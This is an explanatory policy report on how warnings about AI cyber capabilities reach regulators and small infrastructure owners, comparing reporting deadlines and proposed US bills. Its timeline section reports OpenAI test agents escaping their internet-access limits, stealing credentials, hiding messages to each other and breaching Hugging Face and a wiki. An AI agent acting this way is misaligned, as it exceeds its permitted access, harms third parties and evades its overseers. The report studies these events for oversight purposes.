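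It is hard to say how much the cuts have reduced the flow of warnings. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel has seen fewer alerts from CISA over the past year and blames lower staffing and funding. Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. But CISA still issued an advisory in April about attacks on industrial controllers, and it joined the public warning on cryptography in December. Helping thousands of owners understand a notice takes many more people than publishing one, and Walkinshaw and his colleagues have asked GAO to find out what has happened to that help.

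### The center for state and local governments

Cities, counties and school districts have their own ISAC, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security stopped funding it in September 2025 and, according to Warner's office, also barred state and local governments from using federal grants to pay for membership.

Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* lists the center's network monitoring, which uses sensors called Albert to detect intruders, among the services CISA no longer funds. Instead, CISA (2025) offered grants, free scans for weaknesses, phishing tests, regular calls on threats and help from its regional advisers. Those advisers work for the regional offices that lost the six assessments a year later.

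Coverage now depends more on which state a town is in. California pays for its public bodies to join, but a town in a state that doesn't must pay the fee itself or go without. Warner has introduced a bill to restore the federal funding. No current membership figure seems to be public, so it is difficult to tell how many local governments have dropped out.

### Legal protection that keeps expiring

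The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it, protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyber threat. It also protects them from antitrust liability, which could otherwise make competitors nervous about exchanging information.

The cybersecurity information-sharing law expired at the end of September 2025. Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* (2025) reported that small utilities and manufacturers that had no in-house lawyers then had to work out for themselves how to share information safely. Congress revived the law for short periods. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and came back on February 3, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). The latest extension runs out on December 11, according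 to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

Most lawmakers who have worked on the law seem to want to keep it. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and also stopped the quick renewal of the chemical security program in 2023. He says he would support a long renewal if it came with a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

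The uncertainty has done limited damage so far. The law was in force when Anthropic briefed officials in April, and Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were just getting started. If so, the harm falls mainly on newcomers, including many small infrastructure owners.

Daniel believes the law's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to update them. Their coverage of capability jumps is less certain. A warning that a model can write working attacks, with no details of a particular attack or flaw, looks rather different from the technical clues that companies usually exchange, so an AI developer's lawyers might hesitate to share it.

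### Water: 53,000 systems and a few hundred members

The United States has about 148,000 water systems, including 53,000 community systems, which supply the same population all year. Corman testified that only about 420 of the 53,000 belong to WaterISAC, the sector's information sharing center. He called this the lowest participation of any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

His figure appears to come from WaterISAC's 2024 announcement that it had passed 600 members, over 70% of them utilities (600 × 0.7 = 420). Water Finance & Management's *Cyber, physical security fact sheets offer tips for utilities* gives a higher count of more than 640 water and wastewater systems as of 2025. On either count, about 1% of community water systems belong to WaterISAC.

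The share of people served is much larger because the big city utilities have joined. WaterISAC estimated that its members serve 231 million Americans, nearly 70% of the population. A few hundred emails can therefore reach the suppliers of most of the country's drinking water.

The other 100 million or so people either have private wells or rely on more than 52,000 water systems that don't belong to WaterISAC. Those systems serve, on average, at most about 2,000 people each, and some supply rural hospitals. That average is below the 3,300-person threshold in CIRCIA's draft rule, so a typical nonmember would not get alerts through WaterISAC membership and would not have to report an attack to CISA.

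WaterISAC charges annual dues after a 60-day free trial. A partnership with the National Rural Water Association helped it recruit 94 organizations in the first half of 2024, a pace at which signing up the rest would take about 280 years.

Members still need someone to read the alerts. James Lewis, a researcher who helped shape earlier US cyber policy, told McKay that many utilities are "little local facilities" with about 12 employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time. Corman says 57% of water operators expect to retire within ten years, so anyone with a list of whom to call would have to keep updating it.

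WaterISAC told the water sector about Mythos on April 16, nine days after the launch and 12 days before California's bulletin. Its notice, *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), was free for anyone to share and drew on published material, including an emergency briefing that the Cloud Security Alliance had put together with more than 60 experts. WaterISAC pointed out that old operational technology put the sector at notable risk. It recommended the briefing to members' heads of security, which is sensible advice for a city utility, but a plant with 12 employees doesn't have a head of security.

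### What a small utility could do with a warning

Better warnings might not matter much, because there is evidence that small utilities couldn't act on them. *Cyber Resilience*, an article published by WaterISAC, argues that small organizations need money, expertise and tools, and that money won't be enough unless they can get the tools faster. A utility with a staff of 12 probably has nobody with time to run an advanced AI model on the plant's software.

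Some useful precautions are cheap. A utility can change default passwords, take a controller off the internet and practice running its pumps by hand. When pro-Iranian hackers attacked water utilities in 2023, the one in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, switched to manual operation. Corman thinks AI may make the internet "too dangerous" for many water systems, at least for a while. Remote access saves a utility money every day, so its manager needs a good reason to give it up, such as news that attacks have suddenly become much easier.

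Not every operator can disconnect its equipment from the internet. Corman notes that some newer equipment won't work without a connection and that some has no manual backup. A warning is also more useful if it identifies the equipment at risk. CISA's April advisory concerned programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machines, and according to Nextgov/FCW the attackers had targeted equipment made by Rockwell Automation. An operator can check the label to see whether it has that equipment. A notice that a model has become good at attacking software in general gives the operator much less to act on.

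The skeptic is therefore mostly right about giving small utilities access to the model, and partly right about vague notices. The argument is weak against a short, specific warning that lists two or three steps to take within days.

### Warning the suppliers

Small utilities also depend on other companies that could act for them, such as controller manufacturers and firms that monitor customers' networks for intruders. Channel Dive reports that a volunteer project called Franklin connects small water utilities to these monitoring firms. It began with five firms that already had water customers, and its leaders hope to add "tens of thousands" of utilities. If it succeeds, a developer or an agency could warn a handful of monitoring firms and protect plants whose staff never saw the notice.

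This is probably the most efficient way to reach small owners, so the absence of control-system vendors from the first Mythos group looks like a serious omission. The Treasury's voluntary clearinghouse could help by giving their products high priority, since its job includes deciding which repairs come first, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

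Telling suppliers is not a full substitute for warning operators directly. A vendor may fix a controller but be unable to make a utility install the update. Operators of equipment that nobody maintains any more have no supplier to act for them, so they would need a direct warning.

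## How quickly each approach delivers a warning

An infrastructure owner needs to hear about a new capability before attackers have it. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a water plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year might get only one chance to prepare. Laws set deadlines of hours or days, but these are counted only from when someone discovers an incident, comes to believe one has occurred, or makes a formal finding, which can take longer than the deadline itself.

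| Regime | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefings and CAISI's testing agreements | No public deadline | Nothing |
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | Quarterly notice, then 30 days to answer questions | The calendar, then the department's questions |
| June 2026 order on AI models | Up to 30 days' access before release | Counts back from the planned release to other trusted partners |
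| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | A determination or reasonable belief; discovery of the danger |
| EU notice of a large model | Two weeks | Meeting the test, or knowing that the model will |
| EU Code, serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | Awareness, including reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause |
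| CIRCIA, not yet in force | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Reasonable belief; payment |
| NIS2 | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Awareness of a significant incident |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Awareness that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| China's flaw reporting rule | 48 hours | Learning of the flaw |
| Coordinated disclosure, by custom | Usually 45 or 90 days to publication | The finder's report to the maker |
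| US bank rule | 36 hours | The bank's determination |
| DORA | 4 hours, normally within 24 hours of awareness | Classification as major |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Four business days | A finding of materiality |
| Regulation SCI | Immediately, then 24 hours for a written notice | A reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred |
| TSCA premanufacture notice | At least 90 days | Counts back from manufacture |
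| TSCA section 8(e) | 30 days | Obtaining the information |
| EPCRA | Immediately | The escape of the chemical |
| Chemical Safety Board rule | 8 hours | The release |

### One incident, three starting dates

The Hugging Face attack shows how much the starting point matters, because OpenAI later gave dates for events inside the company. Willison (2026) compiled many of these dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. Representative Greg Casar (2026) added others in a letter to the company.

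- On May 26, the agents first got around the limits on their internet access.
- On June 27, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity. They did so again on July 5, and both times the company let its tests continue.
- On July 4, the agents overloaded an internal server that stores software packages. OpenAI canceled the credentials they had stolen, deleted the messages they had left for each other, fixed the flaw they had used and reported it to the server software's maker.
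- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the breach. OpenAI contacted it, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.
- On July 19, OpenAI identified a further attack on its own systems and linked it to its hacking tests.
- On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, because the intruders had used them. OpenAI then realized that the two incidents were the same.

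The next table shows when notice would have been due, counting from three of these dates, if OpenAI had owed every notice and the event that triggers each deadline had happened on the date shown. In reality, the laws bind different organizations, and some were not in force at the time.

| Time allowed | From the first alert, June 27 | From the cleanup, July 4 | From the link to Hugging Face, July 20 |
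|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours or less (EPCRA, Chemical Safety Board, DORA's first report, Regulation SCI's first notice) | June 27 or 28 | July 4 or 5 | July 20 or 21 |
| 24 hours (NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act, SB 53 and RAISE for imminent danger) | June 28 | July 5 | July 21 |
| 36 hours (US bank rule) | June 28 or 29 | July 5 or 6 | July 21 or 22 |
| Two days (EU Code, disrupted infrastructure) | June 29 | July 6 | July 22 |
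| 72 hours (RAISE, CIRCIA) | June 30 | July 7 | July 23 |
| Four business days (SEC) | July 2 | July 9 | July 24 |
| Five days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | July 2 | July 9 | July 25 |
| 15 days (SB 53) | July 12 | July 19 | August 4 |

If California's 15-day deadline had run from the first alert, it would have expired nine days before a 24-hour deadline that ran from July 20. But an automatic alert isn't the same as a discovery, and security teams see many false alarms.

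July 4 is a more plausible start date. By then, OpenAI's staff knew enough to cancel credentials and delete the agents' messages, which might have given them a "reasonable belief" under New York's wording. California's law refers to "discovering" an incident, so OpenAI could have argued that the period there began on July 20. On those readings, New York's notice would have been due on July 7 and California's on August 4, four weeks later, although the time limits in the two laws differ by only 12 days.

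A notice on July 7 would have described only an internal problem at OpenAI, since nobody there had connected it with Hugging Face. But officials would have learned that OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to escape their limits. They would have known this nine days before Hugging Face's announcement, and perhaps before the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI gave warning quickly once it had connected its models to the Hugging Face breach, telling the public a day later, on July 21. According to a Commission official cited in Foo (2026), it told the Commission before the public, so the Commission probably waited a day at most. American law enforcement heard about the breach even earlier from the victim, Hugging Face, which said on July 16 that it had reported the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

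On July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. It said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly, but it gave no dates, so outsiders can't measure how long those owners waited for a warning.

Outsiders don't know exactly when OpenAI learned that its agents had taken over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters' finding that the company's leaders knew weeks before they confirmed the incident on September 5. The Commission wouldn't say when OpenAI's report arrived. Without both dates, outsiders can't tell whether the report, which was due "without undue delay," was late.

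### A capability found in testing

A capability jump involves no break-in, so it would not trigger most of these deadlines. Suppose a company's tests reveal a jump on March 15 and it plans to announce the model on April 7, the date of the Mythos Preview launch. The three rules closest to a capability notice would work very differently.

Section 8(e)'s 30-day deadline would fall a week after the announcement. If lawmakers kept its trigger but shortened the deadline to 72 hours, officials would hear by March 18, which is 20 days before the announcement.

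The EU's two-week notice would probably arrive before the test, since in the earlier example it was due about seven weeks before the model was finished. It could not describe an ability that nobody had measured yet.

A 90-day premanufacture notice, counted back from April 7, would have been due on January 7, more than two months before the finding. If the 90 days had started with the finding instead, the company could not have released the model until June 13. That would have given officials time to act, but also delayed defenders, who had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws by early June.

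Timing is harder to measure in the real cases. The table separates how long officials waited for a warning from how long the people at risk waited, because notifying officials in Washington quickly may do little to help a hospital.

| Case | From discovery to the first official | From discovery to the exposed owner |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Unknown, because neither date is public | At least several weeks for most owners; the start is unknown and the public announcement came on April 7 |
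| Anthropic's lattice results | Unknown, but before publication | Unknown; publication on November 30, 2026, came 14 days after independent experts received them |
| Withheld cryptography findings | Unknown; the companies say they reported promptly | Unknown start; a general warning on December 2, with the algorithms still unnamed |
| DuPont's PFOA blood results, under section 8(e) | Almost 20 years | Almost 20 years, when the residents' lawyer obtained them |

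The figure of "at least several weeks" for Mythos Preview is an inference from the fact that some partners had been using the model for that long before April 7. Anthropic presumably knew why they would want it by the time they started. The large banks heard by launch day at the latest, and WaterISAC notified water utilities nine days after launch.

In the cryptography case, the second interval matters more. Officials had apparently known about the general progress for at least two months before the public warning. The warning didn't name the algorithms, so a utility's wait still wasn't really over.

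None of the three rules limits the second interval, so a prompt report to officials could still leave owners waiting.

### Is a briefing faster?

A briefing can deliver a warning faster than any of these duties. An AI company can call an official about a half-finished test, before it is sure of the result or has decided to release the model. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its limited release. A legal notice usually has to wait until the facts fit a definition, and the company's lawyers may first want to discuss whether they do.

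But nothing compels a company to give a briefing, and the same company can brief one government quickly and another slowly. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before it launched Mythos Preview. After the launch, it declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Hargreaves Lansdown's *European Commission in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic about access to AI models* reports that by the time OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without reaching a similar arrangement.

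American officials weren't all briefed at the same speed either. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed on the Hugging Face attack by July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) doesn't give the exact date of the briefing. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing. On September 2, Casar complained that the company had not answered his question about which government agencies it had told.

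The speed argument for briefings therefore rests on the best examples, where a legal deadline would have added little. A deadline could have helped the people who had to keep asking. It would not have helped much where the company itself was slow to notice a problem, unless the law also required the company to look for one.

### Deadlines in twenty jurisdictions

Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are rare outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. It reviews laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and records where rules are missing.

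Eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no provision requiring reports of serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. In the other twelve, the researchers recorded 27 reporting provisions, only six of which set a specific deadline. Two Indian cybersecurity guidelines set a deadline of six hours, and a Brazilian rule for courts sets one of 72 hours. The other three are EU provisions with graduated deadlines. The remaining 21 provisions use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to later rules or don't mention timing.

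Open-ended wording such as "immediately" can work if a regulator interprets it and is willing to enforce it. The SEC penalized the New York Stock Exchange's owner under a rule that uses that word, and EPA's guidance interprets it as 30 days in section 8(e). Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little too far in arguing that having a deadline matters more than its length, on the grounds that nobody can be late with a report that has no due date. However, many of the provisions in the study have no regulator that interprets the wording and is willing to enforce it.

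The study also found no binding duty in force outside the EU for developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. South Korea's guidelines for financial firms come closest to providing an early warning. Under them, firms should report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the financial system "may occur", but the guidelines are voluntary and apply to the model's users rather than its developer.

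### Do short deadlines produce bad reports?

The Frontier Model Forum worries that tight deadlines lead to hasty reports, and first notices do tend to be incomplete. Hugging Face's announcement of July 16 mentioned limited access to internal datasets. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published a detailed reconstruction on July 27, later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted, and on July 30 corrected its statements about third parties. OpenAI's first announcement didn't mention the four other services, and Casar wrote that later reports revealed a "far larger" incident than the announcement had suggested.

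No law set the timing of either announcement, so these are the ordinary effects of speaking early. They were tolerable because other companies could start checking their systems on July 16, at least 11 days before a finished account would have reached them.

The evidence from legal deadlines is mixed on whether short deadlines make reports worse. The early SEC notices about immaterial incidents look like excessive reporting, but the four-day deadline starts only after a company decides an incident is material, so caution about the definition of materiality explains those filings better than haste. DORA has a much shorter deadline, but the weakest parts of its first-year data were final reports and costs, which firms had weeks to work out. Neither set of figures compares the same kind of incident under a short and a long deadline, so they can't settle the question.

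Regulators have mostly responded by asking for less information at first. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, a different category from general-purpose models, allow an incomplete initial report (Taylor Wessing, 2025). SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers amend their reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the Commission initially asks only for a likely cause, with the definite cause left for the final report. The paper suggests that details such as the number of people harmed could be optional at first, and leaves open how much explanation early reports should include.

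Another option is to set shorter deadlines for more severe incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a range from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. This would save effort on minor cases, but the developer would have to judge severity early, when it knows least about the incident. OpenAI would probably have rated the June 27 alert near the mild end.

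Reporting quickly should be less of a problem for a notice about a capability than for one about a break-in. A company investigating a break-in has to work out who got in, what they took and whether they have left. When Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on Firefox, that result was already most of what officials needed to know. Anthropic might reasonably have wanted a few days to repeat the test and rule out a mistake, but it would not have needed 30 days.

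## Who can be held to account, and proposals to combine the two

If a water utility learns too late that AI models can break into its controllers, its managers will want to know who knew earlier and whom they told. A private briefing may leave no record for them to check. Notification duties should create one, but some of these laws have not yet led to a confirmed report or a known penalty.

For any warning, an outsider can check whether someone had to keep a dated record, whether there is a penalty for staying silent, whether courts or legislators can review what happened, whether any of it becomes public, and whether the recipient has to act.

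| Arrangement | Dated record | Penalty for silence | Outside review | Publication | Must the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefings | Not required | None | Legislators can ask questions | The company's choice | No |
| June 2026 framework | Emails that the government withholds | None in the order | A public records lawsuit | None | No |
| SB 53 | Confidential report | Up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can sue | Yearly summary without names | Only to write the summary |
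| EU AI Act, incidents | Report to the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | EU courts can review fines | None required | No |
| CIRCIA | Confidential report | Subpoena, then contempt | Courts enforce subpoenas | Anonymized warnings | Yes, within 24 hours |
| US bank rule | Confidential notice | Ordinary bank enforcement | Banks can appeal | None | No |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Public filing | SEC enforcement | Courts | Immediate | No |
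| TSCA section 8(e) | Filing with EPA | Daily fines | Courts | Trade secrets removed | No |
| EPCRA | Written report | Fines | Courts | Public | Local officials follow their plan |

Several of these laws have produced few public results so far. Cal OES has not said whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. The European Commission says it has received some reports, but no fine for failing to report is publicly known. The duties in CIRCIA and New York's RAISE Act haven't begun. A lack of penalties doesn't prove that a law has failed, since every company may have complied, but outsiders can't check this when reports are confidential.

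The clearest penalties for late or missing notices were about $10 million each. The one under Regulation SCI came three years after the break-in at the stock exchange's owner, and the one under section 8(e) came 24 years after DuPont's blood tests.

Duties on the recipient of a notice are rarer than penalties. EPA must review new chemicals, and CISA will have to share CIRCIA reports, but most other officials can read a notice and take no further action.

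A company that lies to federal officials in a private briefing can face prosecution, even if it volunteered the information. But without a duty to report, it generally can't be punished for saying nothing.

### How many countries can show that reporting works

A November 2026 comparison by the World Internet Conference looked for evidence that countries' AI reporting systems work, as well as for the rules themselves. Researchers checked each of 24 countries for six things:

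- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- coverage of near misses
- formal arrangements for passing the information on
- a public record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident
- an official response to incidents listed in public databases

They then sorted the countries into five tiers. A country with a channel and a legal duty, but no public record of handling an incident, could not reach the top two tiers.

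Only about a quarter of the countries, roughly six, reached them. On separate measures, about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, around 40% for responding to incidents and fewer than 30% for notifying other countries. Governments seem to be better at monitoring risks than at receiving reports or passing them on.

The study relied on public information up to August 31, 2026, so a confidential system that worked well could look unused. It also excluded general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI. But its standard for passing on information was easy to meet, because sharing among institutions was enough. A country could reach the top tier without warning any hospitals.

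### The argument from candor

The best case for private briefings begins with the fact that a law can cover only what lawmakers thought of when they wrote it. The cryptography findings of 2026 reached the NSA even though no lawmaker had written a statute with them in mind. A company might also hesitate to describe a puzzling test result in a formal notice that a prosecutor could later read.

That fear is realistic, because California's complaint against OpenAI uses incidents that the company acknowledged to investigators. Lawyers for other AI companies could reasonably advise them to write less down. A company that expects punishment for what its tests reveal may also run fewer tests.

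However, if the complaint is right, OpenAI had kept most of those incidents from the public, so a company with no duty to report may still withhold them. Private briefings also offer companies weaker protection than the argument suggests, because the 2015 information-sharing law may not cover them. Companies need legal protection to speak without fear of liability, but legislators can attach it to mandatory reports, as Congress did in CIRCIA, as easily as to voluntary ones.

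### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has offered this kind of protection for decades. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses and their own mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, people who report near misses voluntarily and promptly almost always qualify for immunity from discipline. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

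Reporting is voluntary, but the program has written rules on who gets protection and how quickly they must report. Someone who stays silent gives up the immunity, so fear of punishment becomes a reason to report.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas. People can therefore be candid with one office while another can compel answers. According to the post, commercial aviation has about one fatal accident per 100 million flights, though much of that safety is surely due to better aircraft and training.

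The United States tried to copy the investigating half of this system for cybersecurity. In 2022 the government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which produced a well-regarded study of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. But Congress had not established the board by statute or given it subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating Chinese break-ins at telephone companies.

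Lawmakers could combine a legal duty with voluntary reports, as a proposed railroad bill would. *Federal Lawmakers Roll Out New Rail Safety Bill* describes a 2026 proposal that would make Amtrak and the largest freight railroads take part for two years in a confidential program for reporting close calls, also administered by NASA. A similar law could make AI developers join a near-miss program and could protect the engineers who used it. An engineer might have used such a program to report an event like OpenAI's irregular activity in May 2026.

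AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots because there are so few of them. Immunity is also harder to justify for a large company that ignored its own warnings than for a tired mechanic. An AI program could protect the report and the employee who made it while leaving the company liable for the harm.

The World Internet Conference also proposes that countries share near misses, with specialist contacts in each country and deadlines for responding. Few other proposals would set a deadline for the recipient, but this one is only a suggestion and has no penalties.

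### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress would combine incident reports with outside evaluation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, a week after Hugging Face announced its breach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first.

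The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 with some injury requirements removed. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The developer would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If lives were at imminent risk, it would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the Commerce reports. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

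Another part of the bill comes closer to a duty to report a capability jump. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator and give it access to their records and staff. The Canary Institute post estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds. If "emergent model capabilities" led an evaluator to conclude that its earlier approval no longer held, the evaluator would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

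Courts and legislators could review the secretary's orders much more easily than the informal pressure of 2026. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and send it to Congress within three days. A company could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in federal court.

The post praises the bill but points out several gaps:

- The bill doesn't protect employees who report their employer.
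- A developer's incident report needs to include little more than the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.
- The Under Secretary could not issue subpoenas or demand documents.
- Nothing obliges officials to act on a report.

The complaint about investigative power seems right for smaller developers but is a little too strong for the largest ones, because the Under Secretary could order an extra outside assessment of them after an incident.

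The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The post warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state laws could survive, leaving developers with no duties in this area.

The bill gives infrastructure owners very little. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's incident report but would not have to tell CISA, a utility or a hospital about it. Congress and the president would receive a yearly summary without names, starting by January 2028.

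Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a shorter bill, does set a deadline for the agency that receives the reports. Companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by models to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows one sponsor and no progress since the bill was referred to a committee in June.

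### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models under the bill. An evaluator would have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment that found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

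This trigger depends on what a model could do, and a cyberattack is on the list. But the risk must be "imminent", which is a demanding test. In April 2026 an evaluator might have judged that Mythos Preview posed no imminent risk, because Anthropic was keeping it from the public. The 72 hours also start only when the assessment ends, so a jump discovered between assessments could go unreported for months.

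*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm from blocking the model, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

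Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. A court hearing also has some appeal after the unexplained directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Anthropic had just suffered from government power and had an obvious interest in limiting it. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

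### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI had published its own plan for a federal law in June. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) examines what each provision of that plan would need to work. The plan's duty to report incidents covers only deployed models. Khan finds it still needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules. She warns that defining an incident could take years, as it has under CIRCIA.

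The plan would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, without waiting for an incident, and developers to publish CAISI's findings and their response. A utility could then read an official account of what a new model can do, which none of the bills in Congress guarantees. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. Khan points out that the safeguard would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most work to do.

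Khan also doubts that Congress needs to build a private evaluation industry for roughly five leading developers, since government staff could do the work sooner and more independently. Using government staff would remove a step in reporting because the people who discovered a capability jump would already work for the government, although they would still need a reason to tell anyone outside it.

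| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Onward warning | Penalty or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, incidents | Stolen weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Under Secretary; law enforcement if urgent | None required | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, evaluators | An earlier approval no longer holds | 7 days; 72 hours for imminent risk | Under Secretary; Secretary of Commerce | None required | The evaluator can lose its license |
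| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous incidents, such as evading oversight | 7 days from discovery | Commerce Department | Congress, within 48 hours in the gravest cases | None in PYMNTS's account |
| Anthropic's draft | An evaluator finds an imminent listed risk | 72 hours from the end of the assessment | Commerce Department | None reported | A court can block the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint, testing | Planned release of a top model | Before release, by a deadline still to be set | CAISI | Published findings | Undefined |
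| Near-miss program on aviation's model | An event that could have caused harm | Promptly | A neutral body | Lessons without names | Silence forfeits immunity |

### One capability jump under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most complete of these proposals. Suppose it had been fully in force in spring 2026, with an evaluator already working at Anthropic. Take March 15 again as the day tests showed that Mythos Preview could turn Firefox flaws into working attacks, and suppose the first partners received the model on March 20.

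On March 15, Anthropic would owe no incident report. A test result isn't a theft, a loss of control or an injury.

The bill would help most on March 20. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons can delay its public report, but it must send the report, including its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, to the Under Secretary by the time of the release. Officials would have a dated document 18 days before the public announcement, and Anthropic could face daily fines for not providing it. However, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release, and Anthropic might have argued that its partners had the model for that purpose.

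The evaluator might report nothing, because the bill requires it to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Mythos Preview was helping trusted companies repair thousands of flaws and nobody else could use it, so the evaluator could reasonably decide that its earlier approval still held. A developer could therefore avoid this report because it had responsibly held back a dangerous model. An instruction like EPA's to disregard a product's benefits would help prevent this.

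By late March the Under Secretary would probably know about the jump but would not have to act on it. The Secretary of Commerce might be able to suspend the model, but defenders would then lose it and Anthropic's rivals would not be slowed. Alerting CISA and the agencies that oversee power, water and hospitals would be more useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the related point that existing regulators can sometimes act on reports of harm from AI without new powers. But the bill doesn't require such an alert, and Anthropic could delay its public report for as long as access stayed confidential.

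The law would therefore not change when a small water system found out. Its staff would still hear on April 7 if they followed the news, or on April 16 if WaterISAC's notice reached them.

The evaluators would also arrive late. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until about July to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable evaluator was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one, so the hiring could happen as late as mid-2028. By Anthropic's estimate, many rivals would have caught up with Mythos Preview a year before that.
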